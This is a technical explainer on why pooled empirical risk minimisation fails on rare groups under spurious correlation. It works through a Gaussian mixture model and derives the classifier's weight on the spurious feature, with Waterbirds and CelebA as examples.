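# How correlation between domain and label makes pooled training fail on rare groups: a Gaussian mixture analysis

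## Pooled training, groups and the Gaussian mixture model

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, and most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples. Those examples often contain spurious correlations, in which a background attribute is correlated with the label but does not determine it. A classifier that relies on such a correlation does well on most inputs but badly on the rare ones where the correlation does not hold. Researchers usually illustrate this with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs.

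Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water or forest backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are in forest, so the background alone gives the right answer 95% of the time.

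Bird type is the label here. Scenery is the domain, meaning a background attribute that comes with an example and has no bearing on what the right label is. All the examples that share one label and one domain form a group, so two labels and two domains make four groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list the training counts:

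| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

The majority groups are the two where domain and label agree as they usually do, and the minority groups are the two where they don't. This definition doesn't depend on size, so waterbirds on water count as a majority group even though landbirds on land outnumber them by more than three to one. That gap comes from a separate class imbalance, since only 23% of the birds are waterbirds. Theoretical work mostly starts from a simpler case in which both labels are equally common and so are both domains. Each minority group then has a share α of the data, and each majority group has a share of 1/2 − α. At α = 1/4 all four groups are the same size and the domain carries no information about the label.

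### Average error and worst-group error

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Write ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss, a penalty that is large when a model with parameters θ gives a poor prediction for input x with label y. ERM picks the θ that minimises the average loss over all n training examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

The domain appears nowhere in this expression. That is the sense in which training is "pooled": every example goes into one sum, whatever group it comes from. Sorting the sum by group shows what follows. If group g has n_g examples and the model's average loss on them is L_g(θ), the same quantity equals

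Σ_g (n_g/n) L_g(θ),

so each group counts in proportion to its size. On Waterbirds, the average loss on landbirds on land weighs about 62 times as much as the average loss on waterbirds on land.

A crude rule that uses only the scenery, predicting "waterbird" whenever there is water and "landbird" otherwise, misclassifies all 184 + 56 = 240 images in the two minority groups and no others. Its average error on the 4,795 training images is 5.0%. A second crude rule, which uses only the bird and is wrong on 10% of every group, has an average error of 10%. Selecting by average error therefore favors the scenery rule.

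Worst-group error is the measure that exposes this. It is the highest misclassification rate among the four groups: 100% for the scenery rule, 10% for the bird rule. (Training itself works with a smooth loss, since a raw count of mistakes gives an optimiser no slope to follow, but both measures of performance count mistakes.)

Real networks trained by ERM fall somewhere between the two rules. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on Waterbirds and measured an average test accuracy of 97.3% (2.7% error) and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% (40.0% error). The test set splits each bird type equally between the two backgrounds, so it has enough minority images for a decent estimate. They computed the average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the *training* data, so the 97.3% describes performance on data with the same correlation as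 the training set.

Two things complicate that 40% figure. Some Waterbirds labels are wrong, as Hill and colleagues note, so even a perfect classifier would score a few points below 100%. More importantly, the network classified all its training images correctly, including those in the worst group. It never had to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on another in training, as the two crude rules do, and it failed only on new images. The Gaussian model below describes that trade-off in a classifier too simple to fit all its training data.

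### Four clouds of the same shape

Suppose that each example reaches the classifier as a vector x of p numbers, its features. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the domain d be R or G, with +1 usually going with R and −1 with G. For Waterbirds, read +1 as "waterbird" and R as "water". The Gaussian mixture model assumes that within each group the features follow a normal distribution:

x | (y, d) ~ N(μ^(y,d), Σ).

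Each group is a cloud of points around its own mean μ^(y,d). The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies around that mean and which features vary together. All four groups share the same Σ, so their clouds have the same spread, shape and orientation and differ only in their means.

The second assumption concerns the positions. The vector from the mean of class −1 to the mean of class +1 has to be the same in both domains:

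μ^(+1,R) − μ^(−1,R) = μ^(+1,G) − μ^(−1,G) = Δ_core.

This is the core difference, the part of the features that tells the classes apart whatever the scenery. Moving one term across each side of the equation gives

μ^(+1,R) − μ^(+1,G) = μ^(−1,R) − μ^(−1,G) = Δ_spur,

so the difference between domains is automatically the same in both classes. This is the spurious difference. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, put the point geometrically: the four means are the corners of a parallelogram. (Some papers list the constant spurious difference as a further assumption, but it comes free with the first.)

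With c for the centre of the parallelogram, and s equal to +1 in domain R and −1 in domain G, one line covers all four means:

μ^(y,d) = c + (y/2) Δ_core + (s/2) Δ_spur.

The majority groups have y = s and sit at opposite corners, separated by Δ_core + Δ_spur. The minority groups sit at the other two corners, separated by Δ_core − Δ_spur.

The parallelogram rules out any interaction between label and domain. If a gull were harder to tell from a sparrow against the sea than against a forest, the class difference would be shorter in one domain than in the other, and no single Δ_core would exist.

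### Distance in units of noise

How well two classes separate depends on the distance between their means relative to how much the points scatter. If a single feature has class means 4 apart and a standard deviation of 2 within each class, the means are 4/2 = 2 standard deviations apart. If the standard deviation were 20, the same gap would be only 0.2 standard deviations, and the two classes would overlap almost completely.

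The standard normal distribution function, Φ, converts these distances into error rates. Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(−1) is 15.9%, Φ(−2) is 2.3% and Φ(−3) is about 0.1%. In the first example, a threshold halfway between the class means is 1 unit of noise from each, so the classifier errs on Φ(−1), or 15.9%, of each class.

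With many features, the distance becomes √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ), where Δ is the vector between the two means. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the cloud is wide. δ_c denotes this distance when Δ is the core difference, and δ_s denotes it when Δ is the spurious difference.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) simulate examples with 100 core features, whose means are +1 or −1 according to the label, and 100 spurious features, whose means are +1 or −1 according to the domain. The noise is independent, with variance 100 in each core feature and variance 1 in each spurious one. A single core feature therefore separates the classes by only 0.2 standard deviations, but all 100 together give δ_c = √(100 × 0.2²) = 2. The spurious features separate the domains by δ_s = √(100 × 2²) = 20. The best classifier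 that uses only the core features would still misclassify 15.9% of every group, whereas the spurious features identify the domain almost perfectly. A learner is therefore likely to rely on the spurious features when domain and label are correlated.

When features vary together, measuring in noise units can change both the angle between two differences and which one is longer. In their two-feature simulation, Welfert and colleagues use a core difference of (−1/4, −1/4) and a spurious difference of (0, 1/4). In the original coordinates, the two are 135 degrees apart and the core difference is longer. The covariance matrix has variances 0.002 and 0.003 and covariance 0.002. Inverting it gives Δ_coreᵀΣ⁻¹Δ_spur = 0, so the two differences are at right angles in noise units. Their lengths are then δ_c ≈ 5.6 and δ_s ≈ 7.9, so the spurious difference is longer.

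### The error in any one group

A linear classifier computes a score wᵀx + b, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Finding its error in a given group takes three steps.

1. Within group (y, d) the features are jointly normal, and a weighted sum of jointly normal variables is itself normal. The score therefore has mean wᵀμ^(y,d) + b and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw).
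2. The classifier is wrong when the score has the opposite sign to y, that is, when y times the score is negative. Multiplying by y = ±1 leaves the standard deviation alone and makes the mean y(wᵀμ^(y,d) + b).
3. A normal variable with mean m and standard deviation σ falls below zero with probability Φ(−m/σ).

Putting these together,

error in group (y, d) = Φ( −y(wᵀμ^(y,d) + b) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

The numerator, without its minus sign, is the group's signed margin, which is positive if the group's mean lies on the correct side of the boundary and negative if it lies on the wrong side. The denominator is the noise in the score. A group's error is 50% if its mean lies exactly on the boundary, and higher if its mean lies on the wrong side.

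Because all groups share one Σ, the denominator is the same for all four. Within this model, then, one classifier's errors differ between groups only because the means lie at different distances from its boundary. Substituting the parallelogram formula splits the signed margin into parts:

y(wᵀc + b) + ½wᵀΔ_core ± ½wᵀΔ_spur,

with a plus sign in the majority groups and a minus sign in the minority groups. The first term vanishes when the boundary passes through the centre of the parallelogram. After that, whatever the spurious difference adds to the majority margins it subtracts from the minority margins, in equal amount.

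For example, suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, with means at ±1 and independent noise of standard deviation 1, and each of the two minority groups holds 2.5% of the data. A classifier that uses only the core feature has a margin of 1 and noise of 1 in every group, so its error is 15.9% everywhere. If the classifier instead adds the two features with equal weight, the noise becomes √2. The margin in the majority groups rises to 2 and their error falls to Φ(−√2) = 7.9%, but in the minority groups the two features cancel, so the margin is 0 and the error is 50%. The average error falls by more than a third, to 0.95 × 7.9% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 10.0%, while the worst-group error triples.

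One might suspect that the minority examples are simply harder. In this example they aren't. Train on the minority groups alone and the best linear classifier subtracts the spurious feature where the other added it, for an error of 7.9% again. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) contains the general version of this calculation for one core and one spurious feature with independent noise: the best achievable error on the hard groups equals the best achievable error on the easy ones. The trouble comes from asking one boundary to serve both pairs of groups while weighting them 95 to 5. (If the core and spurious differences are not at right angles in noise units, the two diagonals of the parallelogram have different lengths, and one pair of groups really is easier to separate than the other.)

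### Where the model comes from, and what it stands for

The paper that introduced Waterbirds also did much to popularise worst-group performance as a measure for large neural networks. The 2020 simulation with Gaussian core and spurious features is a special case of the model above in which the two kinds of feature occupy separate coordinates. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) let the differences between the means point in any direction and used the four Gaussians to compare ERM with their own training method. They label the classes 0 and 1 and put the threshold at 1/2, but their expression for each group's error is the same as the one derived here. Welfert and colleagues then replaced bounds on the worst-group error with exact results.

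The Gaussian mixture model usually describes the features a network computes from an image, rather than the image's pixels. A network such as ResNet-50 converts an image into a vector of features, and its last layer is a linear classifier acting on that vector. Welfert and colleagues apply the Gaussian assumption to the inputs of this last layer. So do Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, who build a training penalty on it. This choice of layer fits the observation that retraining only the last layer, on data with better group balance, often repairs much of the worst-group error. According to Hill and colleagues, this repair depends on the network having learned both core and spurious features and relying too heavily on the spurious ones in its last layer.

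It is less clear whether last-layer features share one covariance matrix. Park and colleagues offer two reasons to believe they do. The first is that Seddik and colleagues found that network representations behave like Gaussian mixtures, although they studied images generated by another neural network. The second is neural collapse, a tendency for the features of all training examples in a class to shrink towards the class mean late in training, which would make the group covariances converge. This second reason looks weak, because when Hill and colleagues looked for neural collapse on four benchmarks, including Waterbirds, it either did not occur or began only after the usual length of training. Complete collapse would also leave no spurious difference to analyse in the training data, because all waterbirds would have the same features and so the same mean, whether they were on land or water.

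## Correlation, rarity and mean difference told apart

Papers on this problem often use the term "strength of a spurious correlation", but not always for the same quantity. In most, it is a measure of how often domain and label agree. In some, it is an angle between two mean differences, which depends on that agreement and on how far apart the clouds lie.

### Measures that count examples

In the balanced case α fixes the share of every group, so every measure based on counts is a function of α. Take the correlation ρ between domain and label first. With the label written as y = ±1 and the domain as s = ±1, both have mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation is just the average of the product ys. That product is +1 in the majority groups, which together hold 1 − 2α of the data, and −1 in the minority groups, which hold 2α. Hence

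ρ = (1 − 2α) − 2α = 1 − 4α.

The share 1 − 2α is called the majority fraction, p_maj. Sagawa and colleagues vary it in their 2020 simulations and describe a higher p_maj as a stronger correlation. Since ρ = 2p_maj − 1, each can be calculated from the other, but they are easy to confuse. Park and colleagues label a benchmark of coloured handwritten digits "ρ = 80%", which appears to be a majority fraction. Yao and colleagues use a version in which 80% of the digits in each class share a colour, so the correlation is 0.6. The "correlation strength" λ in *Complexity Matters* (2024) also behaves like a majority fraction, because it enters through the factor 4λ(1 − λ), which takes its zero-correlation value of 1 at λ = 1/2.

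Another option is the imbalance ratio τ from *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2022), which is the number of majority examples divided by the number of minority examples, or (1 − 2α)/(2α). *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) takes the same ratio within each class and says that it determines the degree of spurious correlation.

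Cramér's V, which Yao and colleagues use, starts from the count k̃ that each group would have if domain and label were independent. It sums (k − k̃)²/k̃ over the groups, where k is the actual count, and for two labels and two domains it then divides by the number of examples N and takes the square root. In the balanced case k̃ is N/4 and every group misses it by (1/4 − α)N, so the sum is

4 × (1/4 − α)²N² / (N/4) = (1 − 4α)²N,

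and V = |ρ|. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, instead use normalised mutual information, which measures how much of the uncertainty about the label the domain removes.

| Measure | In terms of α | α = 0.25 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation ρ | 1 − 4α | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Majority fraction p_maj | 1 − 2α | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Imbalance ratio τ | (1 − 2α)/(2α) | 1 | 4 | 19 |
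| Cramér's V | \|1 − 4α\| | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Normalised mutual information | 1 − H(2α) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

(H(q) is the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability q.)

All five measures order balanced datasets the same way, but they differ greatly in how much they change with rarity. When α falls from 0.025 to 0.0025, each minority group becomes ten times rarer and the imbalance ratio rises from 19 to 199, but ρ rises only from 0.90 to 0.99. None of the five gives the number of minority examples. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the smallest group makes up a smaller share of the training data than in Waterbirds (0.9% against 1.2%) but has far more images (1,387 against 56).

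The formulas in the table also hold only when both classes and both domains are equally common. Waterbirds has a majority fraction of 0.95, so 2p_maj − 1 gives 0.90, but Yao and colleagues calculate a Cramér's V of 0.867. CelebA, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark and the domain is gender, is less balanced. Its training set has 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men, 71,629 dark-haired women and 66,874 dark-haired men. Blond hair is correlated with being female, so dark-haired women count as a minority group even though they are the largest of the four.

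Cramér's V is only 0.307 for CelebA, yet Yao and colleagues found that ERM had lower worst-group accuracy there (47.8%) than on Waterbirds (63.7%). The datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, but it shows that V alone is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy.

### The pooled mean difference

Counts leave out what the features look like. To bring them in, start from the line that covers all four group means, μ^(y,d) = c + (y/2) Δ_core + (s/2) Δ_spur, and average over the domains within each class. In class +1, a share 1 − 2α of the examples has s = +1 and a share 2α has s = −1, so the average of s is ρ. In class −1 it is −ρ. The class means are therefore

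- class +1: c + ½Δ_core + (ρ/2)Δ_spur
- class −1: c − ½Δ_core − (ρ/2)Δ_spur

and subtracting one from the other gives the pooled mean difference,

Δ_pool = Δ_core + ρΔ_spur.

If we ignore domains, this vector appears to be the difference between the classes. The correlation determines how much of the spurious difference it includes.

The lengths δ_c and δ_s don't depend on α, and papers that vary them usually do so separately from the counts. Sagawa and colleagues define the spurious-core information ratio as the core noise variance divided by the spurious noise variance. In their simulation it equals δ_s²/δ_c², with a default value of 100. Behnia and colleagues use a ratio equal to (δ_c² − δ_s²)/(δ_c² + δ_s²), which ranges from −1, when only the spurious features carry a signal, to 1, when only the core features do.

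The "spurious magnitude" of Park and colleagues, √(ΔᵀΣΔ), resembles δ_s but uses Σ in place of Σ⁻¹, so it gives noisy directions more weight instead of less. If two features both have domain means 2 apart, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 10, the gaps are 2 and 0.2 in units of noise, whereas this formula gives 2 and 20. Using Σ doesn't affect their formula for worst-group error, because the length cancels there. They also take the absolute value of each coordinate of the difference, which discards its direction.

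### What ξ measures

Yao and colleagues summarise the situation by ξ, the cosine of the angle between the core difference and the pooled mean difference, measured in noise units:

ξ = Δ_coreᵀΣ⁻¹Δ_pool / (‖Δ_core‖ ‖Δ_pool‖), where ‖v‖ = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

Suppose the core and spurious differences are orthogonal in noise units, so that Δ_coreᵀΣ⁻¹Δ_spur = 0. The numerator is then δ_c², and by Pythagoras the length of the pooled difference is √(δ_c² + ρ²δ_s²). One factor of δ_c cancels, leaving

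ξ = δ_c / √(δ_c² + ρ²δ_s²).

ξ is 1 when the pooled difference points along the core difference, and it falls as the spurious part grows. Yao and colleagues therefore say that a smaller ξ implies a stronger spurious correlation. In an appendix to the same paper, they measure the correlation's strength with Cramér's V, which rises as the correlation gets stronger.

The reversed direction is only a matter of convention. More seriously, ξ depends on the product ρδ_s/δ_c, so it can't distinguish a strong correlation from a conspicuous background. With ρ = 0.9 and δ_s = δ_c, ξ is 1/√1.81 ≈ 0.74, and it has the same value with ρ = 0.09 and δ_s = 10δ_c. But the minority groups each hold 2.5% of the data in the first dataset and 22.75% in the second, close to the 25% of perfect balance. A bound stated in terms of ξ doesn't reflect this difference unless α also appears in it separately.

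If the core and spurious differences are not orthogonal, ξ can be completely insensitive to the correlation. For example, when the two differences point in the same direction, the pooled difference does too, so ξ = 1 for every ρ from 0 to 1.

### Three test cases

Extreme cases show why the quantities need separate names. In each of these the core and spurious differences are orthogonal whenever both are non-zero.

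**Strong correlation, no spurious difference.** Let ρ = 0.9 and Δ_spur = 0. The two clouds in each class then coincide, the pooled difference equals the core difference, and ξ = 1. The domain predicts the label very well, but the features contain no trace of it, so no classifier can exploit it. Photographs of birds whose *photographer* correlates with the species would be like this, if the photographers left no mark on their pictures. Sagawa and colleagues simulated the case by setting the means of the spurious features to zero while 90% of examples stayed in the majority groups. Before the change, making the model very large had raised worst-group error, and afterwards a very large model had the lowest. (They gave minority examples extra weight in training, so this tests the effect of model size rather than of plain ERM.)

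**Large spurious difference, no correlation.** Let α = 1/4 and let δ_s be arbitrarily large. The pooled difference is again Δ_core and ξ is again 1. The classifier could identify the domain with near certainty, but the domain is independent of the label, and because the differences are orthogonal, knowing the domain doesn't help in reading the core features either. Balanced groups had the same effect in the simulations, where large models again did best on the worst group.

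Outside this model, balance may not be enough. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) studies linear models whose training data leave some directions of feature space unseen. It proves that a model's sensitivity to the spurious feature depends on the other features as well as on the relation between the spurious feature and the label.

**No minority examples.** When α = 0, ρ = 1 and only two clouds remain, one for each class. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls the absence of whole groups from the training data "perfect spurious correlation". The vector between the two clouds is Δ_core + Δ_spur, and the training data let us estimate this sum but not how to divide it. If the cloud means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the sum is (2, 2). The core difference might be (2, 0) and the spurious one (0, 2), or the other way round. The core difference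 might also be all of (2, 2), as in the harmless first case.

Even if the two parts must be orthogonal, their observed sum doesn't determine them. In noise units, the possible core differences end on a circle (or a sphere, with more than two features) whose diameter is the observed sum, and ξ can be anything from 0 to 1. Yao and colleagues can write down the errors for this case only because their formula takes the core difference as given.

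### Rare groups, rare classes and unseen domains

A group can be rare without any correlation between domain and label. The three datasets below each have two groups with 47.5% of the data each and two with 2.5% each, and differ only in which groups are rare.

| | +1 in R | −1 in G | +1 in G | −1 in R | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated domain and label | 47.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.90 |
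| Rare class (+1) | 2.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 0 |
| Rare domain (G) | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the pooled mean difference is Δ_core. A rare class causes problems by shifting the decision threshold, but it does not make the classifier use the background.

Real datasets combine these patterns, and Yang and colleagues find all three in Waterbirds. If scenery and bird type were independent in that dataset, and the totals for each stayed the same, about 825 waterbirds would be on land and about 953 landbirds would be on water. The actual counts are 56 and 184. The correlation therefore makes both groups rare, and unequal totals explain most of the difference in their sizes.

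The distinction affects which fixes work. Yang and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on data balanced by group, or by class where group labels were missing. Compared with ERM, this improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1% on datasets where correlation was the main problem and by 11.9% where class imbalance was, but made no difference where rare domains were. Balancing the data while the network learned its features helped slightly on the rare-domain datasets, by 1.1%, which suggests that the difficulty lay in the features.

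A domain that never appears in training is a separate problem, because group shares can't describe it. Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph-node scans, has training images from three hospitals and test images from another. Its Cramér's V is 0.0004, so hospital and diagnosis are practically independent, yet ERM classifies only 70.3% of the test scans correctly in Yao and colleagues' experiments. In the Gaussian model, a new hospital would add a pair of clouds somewhere off the parallelogram, and α and ρ don't determine where.

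### What makes a correlation spurious

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the machine-learning literature, explains that in statistics a spurious correlation is one that is coincidental or due to an outside variable. The survey's formal definition for classifiers takes the spurious attribute as given and doesn't include a test for finding one. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) uses the term more narrowly, for high correlations that arise by chance in a finite sample when there are very many unrelated variables. Such correlations tend to disappear with more data. The correlation ρ would remain even with a million more images collected in the same way, because it belongs to the population from which the training examples come.

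Researchers who work on classifiers rarely use a causal definition of spurious correlation. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that 12 of them (about 4%) used one. The most common objection to a correlation, in 44% of papers, was that it fails to generalise to unseen data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it is harmful (28%) or that a human wouldn't use it (18%). Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "rarely a property of the data itself" and more often reflects what a developer or user wants. They also point out that researchers seldom specify *which* unseen data they mean. No correlation holds in every conceivable population, so unless the unseen data are specified, every correlation would count as spurious under the most common objection.

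*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which pooled data cannot identify the spurious feature. Two binary features each predict a binary label, the first correctly 75% of the time and the second 85%. In one account of the data, the first feature is right 75% of the time in both environments, while the second is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the other account, the second feature is right 85% of the time in both environments, while the first is right 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Pooling the two environments in equal parts gives the same joint distribution under both accounts.

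They then built both versions from handwritten digits, with shape as the first feature and colour as the second. In the test data, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. ERM reached about 86% training accuracy in both versions, but its test accuracy was 14.5% when colour was the unstable feature and 80.1% when shape was. Relying on colour was a serious mistake in the first case and mostly right in the second, and nothing in the pooled training data could distinguish the two.

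The Gaussian model has more structure than this. If α is above zero and the spurious difference isn't zero, enough labelled data would in principle reveal all four clouds and the parallelogram they form. Even then, whether a classifier *should* use the difference between domains depends on the population it will serve, or on which groups' errors its users care about.

In the earlier example with one core and one spurious feature, using both features instead of the core feature alone cut the majority groups' error from 15.9% to 7.9% but raised the minority groups' error to 50%. If a share m of the target population belongs to the minority groups, the average error with both features is 7.9% + 42.1% × m, which is below 15.9% when m is less than about 0.19. Scenery is therefore useful evidence for an app whose users photograph birds mostly in their usual habitats, but the same correlation is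 spurious if users photograph birds anywhere, or if we judge the classifier by its worst group.

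## What the pooled classifier learns

The earlier examples used classifier weights set by hand. ERM fits the weights to the training data, and in the Gaussian model with squared loss they have an exact formula.

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not change any prediction, so only the direction of w and the position of the boundary matter. The derivation below covers the balanced case and assumes unlimited training data, so training-set averages equal population averages.

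### The direction under squared loss

The squared loss is (y − wᵀx − b)². It is an odd choice for classification because it also penalises scores that overshoot the correct label, but it has a closed-form solution. Yao et al. and Welfert et al. both use it in their theory.

Setting the derivative with respect to the intercept b to zero gives b = E[y] − wᵀE[x]. Because the two labels are equally common, as are the two domains, E[y] = 0 and E[x] = c, the centre of the parallelogram. Hence b = −wᵀc, and the boundary passes through c.

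**The weights.** Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

Var(x) w = Cov(x, y).

The right-hand side is the average of y(x − c). A group's mean lies at (y/2)Δ_core + (s/2)Δ_spur from the centre, y² is 1, and the average of ys is ρ, so

Cov(x, y) = ½(Δ_core + ρΔ_spur) = ½Δ_pool.

**The pooled covariance.** The total variation in x is the noise within groups, Σ, plus the variation of the group means around the centre. The second part is

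¼(Δ_coreΔ_coreᵀ + Δ_spurΔ_spurᵀ + ρΔ_coreΔ_spurᵀ + ρΔ_spurΔ_coreᵀ).

Expanding ¼Δ_poolΔ_poolᵀ produces the same terms, except that Δ_spurΔ_spurᵀ has the coefficient ρ²/4 instead of 1/4. Adding back the shortfall,

Var(x) = Σ + aΔ_spurΔ_spurᵀ + ¼Δ_poolΔ_poolᵀ, with a = (1 − ρ²)/4 = 2α(1 − 2α).

The number a is the variance, within one class, of the yes-or-no variable that records which domain an example came from. A share 2α of the examples in each class comes from the unusual domain, so a is 0 when there are no minority examples and 1/4 when the groups are balanced.

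**Solving for w.** The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of a matrix M after the addition of a term uuᵀ:

(M + uuᵀ)⁻¹ = M⁻¹ − M⁻¹uuᵀM⁻¹ / (1 + uᵀM⁻¹u).

Applied to u itself, the right-hand side collapses to M⁻¹u divided by the number 1 + uᵀM⁻¹u. Take M = Σ + aΔ_spurΔ_spurᵀ and u = ½Δ_pool. The last term of the pooled covariance then only rescales the answer, and

w ∝ (Σ + aΔ_spurΔ_spurᵀ)⁻¹Δ_pool.

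A second use of the identity, with M = Σ and u = √a Δ_spur, removes the remaining inverse. Write ω = Δ_coreᵀΣ⁻¹Δ_spur for the overlap between the two differences, which is zero when they are orthogonal in noise units. Since Δ_spurᵀΣ⁻¹Δ_pool = ω + ρδ_s²,

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ_core + [ρ − a(ω + ρδ_s²)/(1 + aδ_s²)] Σ⁻¹Δ_spur.

Over a common denominator, the two terms in ρaδ_s² cancel. What remains is

**w ∝ Σ⁻¹(Δ_core + κΔ_spur), κ = (ρ − aω)/(1 + aδ_s²).**

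In the running example with one core and one spurious feature, the overlap is zero and δ_s = 2. With α = 0.025, ρ is 0.9 and a is 0.0475, so κ = 0.9/1.19 ≈ 0.76. ERM gives the spurious feature about three-quarters as much weight as the core feature.

### The same formula in the literature

Yao and colleagues stop one step earlier. In their notation, the ERM slope is proportional to

Σ⁻¹Δ̃ − Σ⁻¹Δ₀ · a₀Δ̃ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ₀/(1 + a₀Δ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ₀).

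Welfert and colleagues reduce the algebra to a single coefficient, c_π₀, which is their name for κ. Their subscripts are easy to misread, because Δ_D is the difference between classes within a domain and Δ_C is the difference between domains within a class.

| Symbol used above | Yao and colleagues | Welfert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Δ_core | Δ | Δ_D |
| Δ_spur | −Δ₀ | −Δ_C |
| Δ_pool | Δ̃ | Δ̄ |
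| α | α | π₀ |
| a | a₀ | β |
| κ | (no symbol) | c_π₀ |

Both papers subtract the domains in the opposite order, hence the minus signs. With these substitutions, all three formulas agree. The papers also code the labels as 0 and 1, which halves w but doesn't change its direction.

When Yao and colleagues later compare training methods, they make a slip by replacing Δ₀ with Δ − Δ̃. In general Δ − Δ̃ equals ρΔ₀, so the substitution is exact only at α = 0.

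κ can be much smaller than ρ, as in the two-feature simulation by Welfert and colleagues. Each minority group has 1/64 of the data, so ρ = 0.94 and a = 0.030. With δ_s² = 62.5 and no overlap, κ = 0.94/2.89 ≈ 0.32. Even so, ERM gives the second feature nearly twice the weight of the first, whereas the core-only direction, Σ⁻¹Δ_core, gives it zero weight.

### Why correlation raises κ and minority examples lower it

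The squared loss itself shows where the parts of κ come from. With the boundary through the centre, the average loss is

(1 − ½wᵀΔ_pool)² + wᵀΣw + a(wᵀΔ_spur)².

The first term is small when the average score in each class is close to its target of +1 or −1. Because Δ_pool contains ρΔ_spur, weight on the spurious difference helps bring the averages closer to their targets, and helps more as the correlation grows stronger. This is why κ has ρ in its numerator.

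The second term is the noise in the score, and the third is the error from scoring the two domains differently. Waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land have the same target, so any gap between their average scores adds error. This error is proportional to a and produces the aδ_s² in the denominator.

When α = 0, the third term vanishes, so nothing in the training data penalises reliance on the domain, and κ = 1. If the data contained *only* the groups where domain and label disagree, ρ would be −1, a would again be 0, and κ would be −1. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* derives these two directions separately for its easy and hard subgroups.

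Pooled training gives a value between +1, which suits the 95% majority, and −1, which suits the 5% minority. In the running example, that value is 0.76. The average weighted by group size would be 0.9, which is ρ, so minority examples influence the result more than their share of the data would imply.

The table gives κ for orthogonal differences. The running example has δ_s = 2, and the 2020 simulations by Sagawa and colleagues have δ_s = 20.

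| α | ρ | a | κ at δ_s = 2 | κ at δ_s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| 0.025 | 0.90 | 0.0475 | 0.76 | 0.045 |
| 0.0025 | 0.99 | 0.0050 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One might read the last column as good news, since κ is tiny when the background is conspicuous. But κ multiplies a vector that is itself very long. A better measure of influence is how far the score moves when only the domain changes. With w = Σ⁻¹(Δ_core + κΔ_spur), that distance is

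wᵀΔ_spur = ω + κδ_s² = (ω + ρδ_s²)/(1 + aδ_s²).

At α = 0.025 and with no overlap, changing only the domain moves the score by 3.0 when δ_s = 2 and by 18 when δ_s = 20. If the core difference has δ_c = 2, changing only the class moves the score by δ_c² = 4. The domain therefore matters less than the class in the first case and far more in the second, even though κ is 17 times smaller in the second. For a fixed α, the domain's effect approaches ρ/a as δ_s grows, which is about 19 here.

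The last row shows how abruptly κ can change near α = 0. With δ_s = 20, κ is 0.33 when 0.5% of examples break the pattern and 1 when none do. κ depends on the product aδ_s², so even very rare minority groups have a large effect on it when the domains are far apart.

If the overlap ω is positive, the core-only direction already scores domain R higher than domain G by ω, even without the correlation. This lowers κ, which can be negative. On balanced data, where ρ = 0, κ equals −ω/(4 + δ_s²). For the score to ignore the domain, κ would have to be −ω/δ_s², which is further from zero. With δ_s = 2 and ω = 2, for example, balanced training gives κ = −0.25 and cuts the gap between domains from 2 to 1. Balancing the groups therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier ignores the background.

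### Cross-entropy

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy. For two labels this is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y(wᵀx + b))), which treats the score wᵀx + b as the log-odds of label +1. Its minimiser has no closed form in general, but it does when each class is a single Gaussian.

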